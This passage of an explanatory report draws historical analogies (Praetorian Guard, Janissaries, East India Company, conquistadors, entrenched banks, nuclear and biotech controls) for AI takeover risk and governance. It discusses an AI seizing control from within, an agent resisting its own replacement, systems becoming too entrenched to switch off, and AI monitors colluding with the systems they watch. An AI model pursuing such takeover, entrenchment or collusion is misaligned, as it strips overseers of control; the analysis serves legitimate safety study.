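Those precautions didn't last. By AD 23 a single prefect, Sejanus, had brought the whole Guard into one fortified camp on the edge of the city. The emperor Tiberius could still remove him eight years later because he kept his plan secret and had a second force, the city's watchmen. He appointed a new prefect, who sent the guards back to their camp with a promise of money while the watchmen surrounded the Senate, where Sejanus was.

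In AD 41 officers of the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula. While the Senate debated whether to restore the republic, other guards proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he gave each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. Later emperors had to pay too. Galba refused, and the guards killed him in 69. In 193 they killed the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, who offered 25,000 sesterces a man. He ruled for nine weeks before Septimius Severus arrived with an army from the frontier.

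Severus dismissed every guardsman and refilled the Guard with soldiers from his own legions. But the new Guard had the same access to the emperor as the old one, and it killed Elagabalus in 222 and two joint emperors in 238. Constantine abolished the Guard in 312.

The Praetorian Guard was dangerous because it was close to the emperor. It was never the strongest force in the empire, and Severus's army scattered it without a battle. Similarly, an AI system that already managed a state's communications and security wouldn't need to be stronger than the whole state to take control from the people running it. But the Guard removed no emperor between 98 and 180, so its position did not always lead to betrayal.

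### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans tried to build loyalty into their soldiers from childhood. From the late fourteenth century, officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them for years before they joined the Janissary infantry. The boys became the sultan's slaves, and for a long time Janissaries couldn't marry while serving. The system was meant to leave them with no family, estate or province to serve instead of the sultan. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles the way AI developers try to instil values in a model before giving it any power.

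The Janissaries were some of the best infantry in Europe, but they did not always obey. They mutinied over pay in 1446, and in 1512 they helped force Sultan Bayezid II to abdicate in favour of his son Selim.

The Janissaries' interests then moved further from the sultan's. During the sixteenth century they gained the right to marry, and their sons began to join the corps. As inflation reduced the value of their pay, many took up trades in Istanbul. They now had families and businesses to protect, and the weapons to do so. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to nearly 38,000 by 1609, while recruitment of Christian boys declined.

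In 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II, who had apparently planned to raise a new army to replace them. Selim III created a modern force alongside the corps, and the Janissaries overthrew him in 1807. Mahmud II spent years winning over officers, clergy and the artillery before he acted. In June 1826 his gunners shelled the Janissaries' barracks in Istanbul, killing thousands, and he abolished the corps, two centuries after Osman's attempt.

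The Janissaries revolted even before the Ottomans let their training lapse, which suggests that the lapse doesn't fully explain the revolts, although the early ones were milder. When the Janissaries deposed a sultan, they always replaced him with another member of the Ottoman family, whereas the Mamluks, slave soldiers in Egypt, took power for themselves in 1250. Perhaps the training made the Janissaries more loyal to the dynasty than to any particular sultan, or perhaps no other ruler would have been accepted. Either way, an agent can keep some of the values it was taught and still refuse to let its principal replace it.

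### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. Its directors in London managed employees about six months away by sea, so an order could be out of date before it arrived. They paid junior clerks as little as £5 a year and let them trade for their own profit. Many of them obeyed the company because dismissal would have ended their private trade.

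Conquest made the East India Company's employees much less afraid of dismissal, because it let them make fortunes from gifts. In 1757 Robert Clive, who had joined the company as a clerk, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after conspiring with the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar. Mir Jafar took the throne and gave Clive about £234,000. Other employees soon grew rich from similar gifts, which the directors in London tried to forbid.

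The Company was also formally an agent of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. In 1765, after it had defeated him and his allies, he appointed it to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for an annual payment to him. It stopped paying him within a decade. When famine struck Bengal in 1769, the Company went on collecting taxes while at least a million people died, and possibly several million.

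Britain regained control of the East India Company slowly. In 1772 the Company, close to bankruptcy, asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and imposed new rules on how it governed. A government board began to supervise its political decisions in 1784, and later laws ended its trade. In 1857 most of its Bengal army rebelled, although its other two armies largely stayed loyal. The following year, Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown.

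The Company therefore escaped the Mughal emperor's control but not Parliament's. Parliament could rewrite the Company's charter, the Company needed Parliament's money, and Britain had a stronger navy. Emperor Shah Alam had only a legal title, and the British deposed and exiled the last of his successors after the 1857 rebellion. Parliament's control did little for the people of Bengal, to whom the Company had never answered. An AI system that stays under its developer's control could likewise harm everyone else.

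### How often do armed forces turn on their governments?

Data on coups give a rough idea of how often agents turn on the rulers who gave them power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

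Coups are hard to count. Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier lists containing 2,141 possible events. Among those they had to check, they couldn't confirm that 171 had happened at all, and in another 167 nobody had openly challenged the leader.

*Coups and regimes*, a political science dissertation that draws on their work, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. A country-year is one country existing for one year, and there were over 12,000 of them in that period. That makes about four attempts and two successes per 100 country-years.

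Small annual risks add up. If every country faced a 2% chance of a successful coup each year, about 40% would have at least one in 25 years. In practice the risk is concentrated, with eleven countries accounting for 154 of the 491 attempts and Bolivia alone for 23, while many countries have had none.

The rate also depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Even without the conspiracies, that is nearly twice as many as in the dissertation. Both counts leave out losses of control short of a coup, such as the Janissaries' mutinies over pay.

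Even so, the figures contradict Armstrong's generalisation. Most armies could overthrow their governments, yet in most years they don't try. One reason is that a plotter can't be sure the thousands of other people in the army will follow. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003), which applies principal-agent theory to the American military, adds that officers accept the right of civilians to supervise and punish them. Feaver was therefore more concerned with officers who quietly avoid orders than with coups. The American military is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because a stronger agent has obeyed a weaker principal for more than two centuries. But its obedience relies on beliefs shared by soldiers who are also citizens, and the precedent doesn't show how to produce such beliefs in a machine.

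Less secure governments have relied more on rivalry between their own forces. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers from coups. All three gave important commands to relatives or members of trusted groups, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the army and each other. The second army only had to fight plotters in the capital until their attempt collapsed, not win a war against the regular army. These measures often make the military less effective, because rulers promote trusted officers over able ones and stop units from working closely together.

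Guards can still betray the ruler they protect. In July 2023, GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* reported that members of Niger's presidential guard had detained the president, and the coup succeeded. Powell and Thyne recorded another coup attempt there on 29 August 2026.

Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) found that rival armed forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year. Janissaries who feared being replaced by a new army overthrew the Ottoman sultans Osman II and Selim III. This suggests that AI developers set up independent monitors before a system has anything to lose from them. The monitors would also have to be unwilling to cooperate with the system they watch, which is harder to check if both are AI models.

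### Does the Spanish conquest show that a small AI could take over?

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro were outsiders who had never served the Aztec or Inca rulers. They arrived with a few hundred men and eventually brought down empires of millions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used their conquests to challenge the idea that an AI would need overwhelming power to take over the world.

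Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168. Kokotajlo guessed that there were similar conquests in the same period, and found those of Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can win if its technology, strategy and diplomacy are better than its opponents', "but not that much better".

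Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, replied that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started a civil war. Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Incas. Barnett attributed this to Africans' immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo answered that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that disease hadn't helped Afonso. Barnett thought this comparison was misleading, because a society that loses so many people also loses its ability to organise. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

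Many historians reject the picture of a few Spaniards against an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argued that indigenous people were central to both sides, and Publishers Weekly summarised the conquest he described as "in many respects a civil war between natives". By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies at the final siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army.

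*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books that mostly follow this approach. They tend to play down technology and disease, and several stress how long the conquest took. Restall argues that it was never complete in the sixteenth century, and the Spaniards needed 40 years to defeat the last Inca state. The books also describe failures. Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many people crossing the snowbound Andes, and found that a rival had got there first. A German banking family governed Venezuela for less than 30 years. Kokotajlo acknowledged in a later talk that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved.

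Some historians still credit technology for the Spanish victory. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003, reprinted on the website Hall of Maat) argues that the Spaniards came close to disaster several times, but that they or a later expedition were bound to win eventually. She also thinks their technology kept their allies with them. Many allies left when the Aztecs captured about 40 Spaniards during the siege, but they came back after a ship arrived with gunpowder and crossbows. Ten ships had already brought men and supplies in 1520 and early 1521, so Kokotajlo was wrong to say that Cortés succeeded more or less without outside support.

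Townsend also doubts the most famous part of the story, in which Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage a week after meeting him. The source is Cortés, who had launched his expedition illegally and needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted to Spain. She thinks the arrest probably came about five months later, when a rival Spanish army landed and Cortés was desperate.

The remaining conclusion is narrower than the one Kokotajlo first drew. A small group with a real advantage can come to rule a much larger society by joining its internal conflicts. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo himself described takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies. The people of Tlaxcala had sensible reasons for helping Cortés destroy their Aztec enemies. A government or company might likewise give an AI system more power because the system was helping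 it against a rival.

### When switching off costs too much

An agent can become so entrenched that the people in charge dare not dismiss it, even though they still have the formal authority to do so and it has never overpowered anyone.

Banks are the clearest example because they lend to each other and process each other's payments, so one failure can spread. The American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, and lending between financial firms froze. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed many other firms' investments. In October Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. American regulators had the power to close banks and closed almost 500, mostly smaller ones, between 2008 and 2013, but they hesitated when too many others depended on a bank.

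After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required large banks to prepare plans for an orderly closure. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse when customers began withdrawing their money in March 2023. The authorities decided that using the plan was too risky and instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse, which left Switzerland with one even larger bank. A shutdown plan may therefore be of little use if nobody is confident enough to carry it out.

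The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is entrenched for a different reason. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass this on. Originally they had no way to check it. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, which it meant to be used only inside the country. The announcement leaked to a larger network, which passed it on. Routers use the most specific route available, and the false route was more specific than YouTube's own, so for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached YouTube.

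Engineers know how to design a safer protocol than BGP, but nobody can order every network to switch, and a network that dropped BGP on its own would cut itself off. So engineers have repaired BGP while it runs. The owner of a block of addresses can now publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. By 2024 such records covered about half of the internet's routes. They would have let networks reject Pakistan's false claim, but networks can't use them to check the whole path that traffic takes. An entrenched system can therefore become safer without being switched off, though in this case it took decades.

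The return of GPT-4o is a much weaker case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users excessively. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but within days the protests that Miller described led it to restore the old model for paying customers. Nothing suggests that the model tried to bring this about. OpenAI was not trapped either, since keeping an old model available cost it relatively little. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

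GPT-4o's retirement succeeded because almost everyone had already moved to a replacement. The decision would have been much harder if hospitals or payment systems had depended on the model and needed months to test a substitute. A company can find out how entrenched an AI agent is by switching it off for a day while the stakes are low and seeing what stops working.

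## Have scientists and governments held back a dangerous technology before?

A technology is easiest to stop before hospitals, banks or armies depend on it. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several technologies that early, sometimes before anyone had built them. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than officials once feared. But the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons, and American export controls failed to keep strong encryption from people determined to get it.

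### Secrecy over nuclear fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd realised that an element whose atoms released two neutrons after absorbing one could sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps power a bomb. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilárd feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that fission released. He had no way to check or enforce compliance, and the effort failed when a single team, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused and published its results in March and April 1939. Within days of the April paper, the German chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Ministry in Berlin about a new kind of explosive.

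Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. Szilárd also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. This may have slowed the German programme, although the army had other reasons for deciding in 1942 that it couldn't build a bomb during the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

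In 2015, Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that she judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. The philosopher Toby Ord was more sceptical, because Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that an AI developer with equally tight security would still have rivals close behind. It would therefore have little time for safety research just before building a very powerful system, and shouldn't leave the research until then.

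### Racing a rival who was behind

Szilárd's fear of Germany also led him to campaign for an American bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the United States probably wouldn't have made such an effort without scientists like him, and that they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The project took 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The figure of a decade is a guess, since nobody knows what a peacetime government would have done. But the scientists were wrong about Germany. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that it had no serious bomb project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

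The Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs then led analysts to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers by September 1961. Probably only about four were ready for use.

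The correction didn't end the build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its own force. The false estimate wasn't the only cause, because the air force and its supporters in Congress wanted more missiles anyway, but it had helped create plans, contracts and political promises that remained after it was corrected. More recently, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia upgrading their arsenals to address perceived gaps in their ability to deter each other.

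AI companies and governments could also race against a rival whose position they overestimate. A model of technology races that Hatz describes suggests this would be most dangerous between closely matched competitors. It also suggests that spending on safety can backfire if it makes a developer confident enough to deploy a less mature system sooner. Most scholars in Hatz's review think "arms race" is the wrong term for AI as a whole, because AI has many civilian uses, but false beliefs about a rival can speed up commercial races as well as military ones.

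### International control of the bomb

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal to the United Nations, and it became known as the Baruch Plan. The idea was that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a national factory was making fuel or bombs, but if only the authority could run such factories, any country caught operating one would obviously be breaking the rules.

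The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December 1946, and the plan got no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attributed the plan's failure to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also thought it remarkable that powerful people had considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb at all, and argued that the shock of a new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stressed instead that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve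 American dominance. Rivals would probably see an AI agreement that froze one country's lead the same way.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed in 1968, let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and those countries promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they keep this promise by accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the sites that hold it. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

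Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine today. Five are the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have them, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb, in 2006. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because many countries relied on American protection and others never wanted a bomb, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. Inspections also failed badly in Iraq, where inspectors didn't detect a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking mainly the sites that Iraq declared, and it later gained wider powers.

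### Asilomar and its legend

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some planned to put genes from an animal tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, and others worried that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, with sealed laboratories for the riskiest, and called for weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

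*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, calls the moratorium a widely recognised success. It cites Berg's recollection that every academic and industrial laboratory observed the moratorium. But Berg helped organise it, and nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months. Compliance became easier to enforce in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Even then, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used an unapproved piece of bacterial DNA in 1977 while racing to clone the gene for insulin.

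Historians have also questioned the popular story that scientists foresaw a danger and governed themselves. Susan Wright argued that the scientists narrowed the problem to accidents, which they could solve with better laboratories. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. The scientists also had self-interested reasons to act. Lawyers at the meeting warned that laboratories could be liable for accidents, and many scientists hoped that rules of their own would prevent stricter laws. Not everyone trusted the scientists, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

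The feared cancers never appeared, and the guidelines were much looser within a few years. The moratorium shows that a small group of scientists can stop for a few months when they share a narrow concern and mostly depend on the same funders. We can't infer from it whether they would have stopped for years or given up something very profitable.

Biologists had less success restraining the editing of human embryos. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers knew about his work and didn't stop it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the subject, because the 1975 argument was about laboratory safety, whereas embryo editing raised ethical questions that many more people disagreed about.

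### The biological weapons treaty

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and supported its conclusions. At the time, their government was building a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to develop biological weapons, partly with the new genetic techniques.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at Biopreparat and related laboratories, where they worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Laboratories that develop vaccines and medicines use much of the same equipment, which gave the programme a plausible cover.

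In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Much of the truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

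The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, so a government can restrain itself without inspectors. But its military had little need for these weapons because it had nuclear ones. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft. It argued that inspectors would still miss cheating and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories.

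### Controls on encryption

Until the 1970s, American encryption was mostly a government activity. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer recounts that the NSA first tried to stop the government from funding the research. When that failed, it negotiated with universities, which agreed to a limited national security review of papers.

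The agreement weakened as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies had to sell weaker versions abroad. Some used keys of 40 binary digits, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on 250 computers. Determined foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet from 1991, and in 1995 its supporters printed the code as a book, which they could export legally.

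The National Research Council concluded in a 1996 report that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government removed most of the controls by 2000. The controls had probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but they also cost American companies sales and left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023. The NSA also lost much of the public's trust in the fight.

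### What made control possible

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, genetic engineering, encryption and the internet to see which features had shaped how they were controlled. The table gives three of them and adds frontier AI as of late 2026.

| Technology | Resources needed to compete | Physical things to control | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Uranium, plutonium, missiles and test sites | Strong after Hiroshima |
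| Genetic engineering | Modest | Cell cultures, laboratories and patients | Strong in 1975, weaker over embryos |
| Encryption | Small | Almost none | Brief, then lost |
| Internet | Large at first, then falling | Cables and computers | Few people saw a serious danger at the start |
| Frontier AI | Very large to train a leading model, small to adapt a published one | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model | Partial and disputed |

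Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI models take enormous resources to build. Training one requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The investors in Stargate, a programme to build AI data centres, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

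Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), AI looks much more like encryption. Anyone can download, copy and change an open-weight model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that people can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it on a little dangerous data. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading closed ones. Their developers still need large numbers of chips, so a limit on training could stop the next model, but nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded.

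Vermeer suggested that governments use nuclear-style controls if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment they can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he preferred rules like those for genetic engineering, which trusted scientific bodies developed with researchers, and warned against repeating the encryption controls. Frontier AI can now fit both descriptions in turn, since a dangerous ability may first appear in an expensive closed model and later in one that anybody can download. Controlling the first model would then mainly give people time to prepare defences.

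Agreement on the danger has grown since Vermeer wrote. He noted that AI developers, including many who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, promptly ignored it. By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers were asking for a way to slow down.

### How useful is nuclear history?

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas. The first is the early years of a new technology, as in the studies of Szilárd and Baruch. The second is strategy between rivals, including a proposal to adapt mutual assured destruction into a threat to sabotage any country that tries to build superintelligence alone. The third is international bodies and treaties, often modelled on the IAEA. Many works cover this area, though most of them also point out that software changes faster and is harder to track than uranium. The fourth,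 covered by the most recent works, is domestic safety rules. Some of these rules would require a developer to show that a risk is below a set limit before going ahead, as operators of nuclear power stations must.

Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where it doesn't provide a template. Nuclear strategy gives people precise terms for discussing deterrence and stability. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Because governments once seriously considered international ownership of uranium, people can now propose equally ambitious controls on chips without seeming absurd.

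This finding partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. Each had to draw explicitly on nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, which left out most people who think that history has nothing to offer. The review records how scholars use the comparison but doesn't measure whether it leads to better policy.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is leading policy astray (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make decisions that affect millions of people. Gibbons accepts the comparison as a warning against giving one person so much power. But a missile does its damage directly within half an hour, whereas a released model can do harm later, when many people misuse it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that nuclear weapons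 have no counterpart to releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI's military value rises gradually, while a country's first nuclear bomb transforms its position at once. A treaty can forbid a country from having any nuclear bombs, but it is harder to define exactly how capable an AI system must be before a treaty should forbid it.

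By Bartha's test, these differences matter for some conclusions and not for others. Public release is a critical difference for anyone who wants to keep advanced AI within a small group of countries, because one member could publish its model. It matters less for the danger of losing control of a model, which could arise inside a company before any release. It has no bearing on the missile gap, which depended only on one side misjudging the other.

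### Could anyone check a limit on AI?

The Soviet biological programme shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification in 2023 for its lessons about AI and was cautiously optimistic. According to Hatz, Baker argued that verifying AI agreements could be made no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had successfully handled, if the agreements focused on things that can be verified, such as chips, and if governments developed the methods and institutions in advance. That is a lot to require, because chips don't give off radiation and so are harder to find than nuclear material, and a stolen or published copy of a model can escape hardware controls altogether.

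Better monitoring may not be enough to secure an agreement. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Inspections were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

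Daley applies this to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that are hard to tamper with, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. Closer inspection would give each side more assurance but also reveal more about the other's work. Hiding sensitive details would leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand further inspections. Daley also accepts that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join.

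A limit on training size also becomes less effective over time, because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If they needed only a third as much each year as the year before, then after three years a run 1/27 the size of the original limit would produce an equally capable model, and inspectors would have to look for such runs in many more places. By contrast, the amount of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, 8 kilograms, hardly changes from year to year.

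Countries agree most easily to give up things they don't want. In November 2024 the United States and China publicly agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks described as modest progress. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader would want to hand that control to a machine anyway. Both governments do want more capable AI, so this agreement is weak evidence that they would agree to limit it.

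### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter on 28 July 2026. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatures. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

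The AI employees who signed the letter asked for less than Berg's committee did in 1974. Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments, while the employees asked for the means to slow down later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing such arrangements without waiting for the government. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists had. They also have rivals abroad who don't depend on American research grants.

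In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had earlier acknowledged an argument for continuing, which is that authoritarian governments will build AI if careful companies don't. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

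The speed limit targets something like Good's intelligence explosion. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer produces such a model every six months and the wait adds to that time. Each cycle would then take eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. If automated research cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four months and slow progress by two-thirds to three-quarters. The rule would have the greatest effect when progress was fastest.

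Resident evaluators could see much more than the FAA's engineers saw at Boeing, and they would correct the main weakness of the biological weapons treaty. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and American companies could then argue they were losing a race. The missile gap suggests officials should ask for good evidence of a rival's progress before accepting that argument. Even a modest agreement to exchange warnings, of the kind Daley describes, could provide some of that evidence.

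Critics disagree about who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and that AI's future isn't inevitable, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Cold War history supports his suspicion of insiders. *Strange Stability* (2026), which discusses historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes experts who campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. A conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules, even though it doesn't make a proposal wrong.

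Others think the proposals don't go far enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances by restricting large training runs and some research, while letting people keep using today's safe systems. Like the Baruch Plan, this would require either trust between rivals or inspections good enough to replace it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

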